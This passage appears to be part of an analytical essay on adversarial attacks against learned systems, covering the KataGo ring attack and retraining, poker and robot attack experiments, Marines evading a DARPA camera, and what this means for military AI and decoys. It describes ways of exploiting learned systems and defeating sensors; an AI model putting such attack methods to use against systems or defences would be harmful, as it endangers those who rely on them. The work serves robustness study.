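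Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. The adversary trained first against early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a handwritten rule that stopped KataGo from passing while passing could still affect the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the new version.

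The researchers repeated the training against the corrected program, using about 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's own training. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. With ten million steps, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. With so few games, the true loss rate could plausibly be between about 58 and 83 per cent.

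The adversary was bad at Go in general, and amateurs could beat it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the adversary captured its ring of stones.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose.

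### Retraining and new attacks

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began using positions with such rings to start 0.08 per cent of its training games. By May 2023 a new network won all 50 test games against the old adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, adding about 50 per cent to its training computation, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games against that network with 4,096 search steps.

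Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. They attacked later versions of KataGo that had trained on more ring positions, ran nine rounds of attack and retraining themselves, and built a Go program with a different kind of network, called a transformer. They found new attacks against all three:

| Defended program | Search steps per move | Games won by a new attack |
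|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of retraining | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The attack in the top row was new. KataGo gave away two stones in a position where the rules then stopped it from recapturing. The other attacks in the table were variations on the ring, which human players could easily have handled.

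The defences did make attacks harder. The attack that won 81 per cent of games at 512 search steps won only 4 per cent at 4,096. The win rate of a different attack, on the December 2023 network, fell from 65 per cent at 4,096 steps to 27 per cent at 65,536, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the program to resist them. A defender who has seen an attack can therefore correct the fault with relatively little computation, but an enemy in war could keep a new attack secret until an important battle.

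The latest KataGo network in these results dates from May 2024. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one, but with a two-stone head start worth about 17 points. In the second game he chose an opening that filled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *South Korean Go Player Shin Jin-seo Beats KataGo* (2026, in Chinese). KataGo had only 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

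Guancha's *World No. 1 Beats AI With a Two-Stone Handicap* (2026, in Chinese) describes how Shin avoided fights and took secure territory in the deciding game. Neither account mentions a ring or any other trick. The best human player needed two extra stones to win by playing well, whereas the ring attack let a weaker player win even after giving the AI nine extra stones.

### Tests in other games, robots and the field

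People trying to beat a program by hand may miss its weaknesses. In April 2019 OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five, a learned system for the team computer game Dota 2. It won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 competitive games and lost 42, to 29 teams. It could still have had weaknesses that nobody found, since Go players had used KataGo for years without exploiting the ring. The public also had only a few days, and OpenAI had limited the game to 17 of its more than 100 characters.

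*When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested an attack that removes some of a player's options, much as jamming a radio link would. In Leduc, a simplified form of poker, a normally trained program scored an average of −0.58 when the attack began. Programs that continued training under the attack ended at about −2.65, so adapting to it made them worse. In another test, an attack prepared against one program also worked on programs trained separately.

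In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI agents wrote attack and defence software for a simulated car that had to drive 60 m along a clear road and a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk 3 m. Over eight rounds, new attacks beat old defences and new defences recovered some ground, but some failures persisted. By the fifth and sixth rounds of one test, the attackers were targeting the latest defence itself. The researchers ran each contest only once, so the order of wins and losses might differ in another run.

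The best-known military example is a field test that Scharre recounts in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days training a camera system to detect Marines walking around it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the camera undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a fir tree.

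The system had learned to recognise walking Marines and had no examples of somersaulting ones. But the test was small, with a few days of training data and no human guard for comparison. A current vision system trained on far more images would probably do better.

### What changes when behaviour is learned

**Learned systems have no written rules to inspect.** *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Military Applications* (Hagos and Rawat, 2024) contrasts rule-based systems, whose decisions people can usually trace, with neural networks, whose decisions are hard to explain. After the Patriot battery shot down the Tornado in 2003, investigators could identify the criteria that had caused the mistake.

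Wang and colleagues could only narrow down the fault in KataGo. They compared the network's activity in two positions that differed by one stone, only one of which contained a ring. The activity was similar up to the 25th layer, then diverged sharply in a few parts of the 26th. This suggests where the problem lies, but it doesn't give engineers a line of code to correct. The handwritten rule about passing stopped one attack completely, whereas retrained programs rarely won every game even against attacks they had trained on.

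**Learned systems can have weaknesses that a human would not think to look for.** An officer who wants to fool a missile crew can imagine sitting at their radar screen. Imagining oneself in KataGo's place would not have revealed the ring attack, because a human there would have seen the danger. Automated searches are better suited to finding such faults, and they are becoming easier to run. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that both attackers and defenders can use to search for situations a program handles badly. It does not require training an adversary first.

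**An enemy that captures a learned system can test it repeatedly.** The British learned what German radar equipment could do from the set their commandos captured at Bruneval in 1942, but they still had to observe how the controllers used it. A captured drone could contain the decision-making as well as the equipment. The enemy could then run millions of tests without risking an aircraft or alerting the defender. By contrast, even after successfully provoking a missile battery 20 times, an enemy can't be sure how often it will respond.

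Encryption might prevent this, but an enemy may not need the copy. The Go expert, for example, worked from game records, and researchers have fooled image-recognition systems without inside knowledge of them (Kott and Stump, *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield*, 2019). *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) expects many weapons to use civilian models, and an enemy may also be able to study the original models.

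If a trick has an independent 80 per cent chance of fooling each of ten crews, the chance that it fools all ten is about 11 per cent. Against ten copies of one program in the same situation, the chance stays at about 80 per cent because every copy has the same flaw. Real crews fall between these two cases because they share training and orders. In 1982, for example, most of the Syrian batteries fired at the Israeli decoys.

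Feldman and colleagues therefore recommend using several different models for the same task. The Go results partly support this. The adversary that won over 97 per cent of its games against KataGo won only 6.1 per cent against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, but people who understood the ring attack beat both of these programs. Against the transformer program, the original adversary won 2.5 per cent of games, and one retrained to beat it won 78 per cent. Using different models can stop an enemy from reusing an attack unchanged, but the enemy may be able to adapt it.

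**Retraining can close one gap and leave or open another.** *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of machine-learning models, describes the same cycle in other areas of machine learning. Training against one simple attack led to more elaborate attacks, then to another defence, and then to attacks on that defence. A comment on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* compares retraining KataGo to squeezing a balloon, which only moves the bulge. It is hard to prove that retraining created a new fault, because a new attack may exploit one that was already there.

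**Random responses do little to help a system that misidentifies its targets.** In the decoy game, the crew know that they cannot tell a decoy from an aircraft, so varying their response protects them. A learned system may be confident in a wrong identification. Suppose it mistakes 95 per cent of disguised drones for birds and fires only at what it identifies as drones, so it engages 5 per cent of the disguised drones. If its operators make it also fire at a random tenth of the objects it identifies as birds, it engages 14.5 per cent of the disguised drones, but it also fires at a tenth of the real birds. A second sensor that the disguise does not fool would help much more.

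### What stays the same

A battery runs out of missiles whether a crew or a computer chooses the targets. If a learned system correctly ignores 95 per cent of decoys, a raid with 100 decoys will still draw about five of the six missiles at a typical SA-2 site. Better recognition forces the attacker to use more decoys to saturate the site, but does not prevent saturation.

A radar controlled by a learned system still reveals its position whenever it transmits, although the system might time its transmissions better or rely more on other sensors.

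If a decoy returns exactly the same radar echo as an aircraft, no software can distinguish them by that echo alone, however it was trained. A learned system could still use the target's route, its radio signals or a camera image. Kott and Stump likewise expect checking different kinds of data against each other to protect against deception.

Speed also pushes machines and people towards fixed responses. Feldman and colleagues compare combat between machines to unarmed fighting, in which fighters have time to assess each other at first but must strike by reflex once the exchange begins. An opponent who knows the reflex can try to trigger it. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that machines might react to each other so quickly that a conflict escalates before people can intervene.

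### The case for learned systems

Learned systems could be less predictable than drilled crews, because a computer can easily keep to a random mix of actions, which people find hard to do.

Games with hidden information give better evidence for this than Go does. Wang and colleagues point to counterfactual regret minimisation, a method that programs have used to beat professional poker players. It looks for a mixture of actions that an opponent cannot exploit. Researchers have used a related approach in Stratego, a board game in which players cannot identify their opponent's pieces. KataGo's self-play training is not designed to find such a mixture, so its weakness may be due more to how it was trained than to learning in general.

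Learned systems have also done well in simulated air combat. In August 2020 a program by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a DARPA contest. But the program received its opponent's exact position, so the contest did not test it against jamming or decoys. Five short fights also gave the pilot little chance to find a weakness. In 2023 learned software flew a modified F-16 against an F-16 flown by a human, but DARPA did not publish who won.

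An army could also send a correction to every copy of a program at once, whereas it would have to retrain crews in many places. KataGo's developers took about five months to make it resist the original ring attack, which is within the range of times that many wartime countermeasures took. An army with more computers could probably do this faster, but it would also need to test that the new version had not become worse at something else.

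The correction also has to reach the weapon, and Kott and Stump expect jamming and radio silence to interrupt communications. They also warn that the few examples available from the battlefield may include deliberate deceptions. A system that learned continuously from what it saw would need fewer updates, but the enemy could try to mislead it, much as Egypt's repeated exercises before October 1973 misled Israeli analysts.

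Hagos and Rawat recommend that military systems combine learned recognition with written rules, because a network can identify patterns while the rules limit what the system does. People can also change the rules for each mission. On American warships with the Aegis combat system, officers and senior crew prepare sets of automated responses before a deployment, and the captain chooses which to activate. An enemy who studied one deployment might therefore face different behaviour on the next.

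### How far a game resembles a war

According to Tseng and colleagues, it should be unusually easy to build a robust system for Go. KataGo plays far better than humans, and the game has a fully visible board and a limited number of legal moves. A weapon has to work with poor sensor data against an enemy who can do many things the weapon's designers never considered. If a program this strong can fail in such simple conditions, a weapon's success in ordinary tests is weak evidence that it is safe from exploitation.

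In other ways, Go is easier for the attacker than war is. The adversary could play as many games as the researchers could run against an opponent that never changed. A real enemy might have only an old version of the software, or none, and the defender might update it after the first loss. KataGo also played alone, so one bad mistake could lose the game, whereas if one battery misses a drone, a neighbouring battery may stop it.

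An attack also has to work physically. In Go, a stone lands exactly where the player puts it, but a drone that has to approach at a particular angle to confuse a camera may meet wind, dust or poor light. The trick will then work only if it still confuses the camera when the angle or visibility changes.
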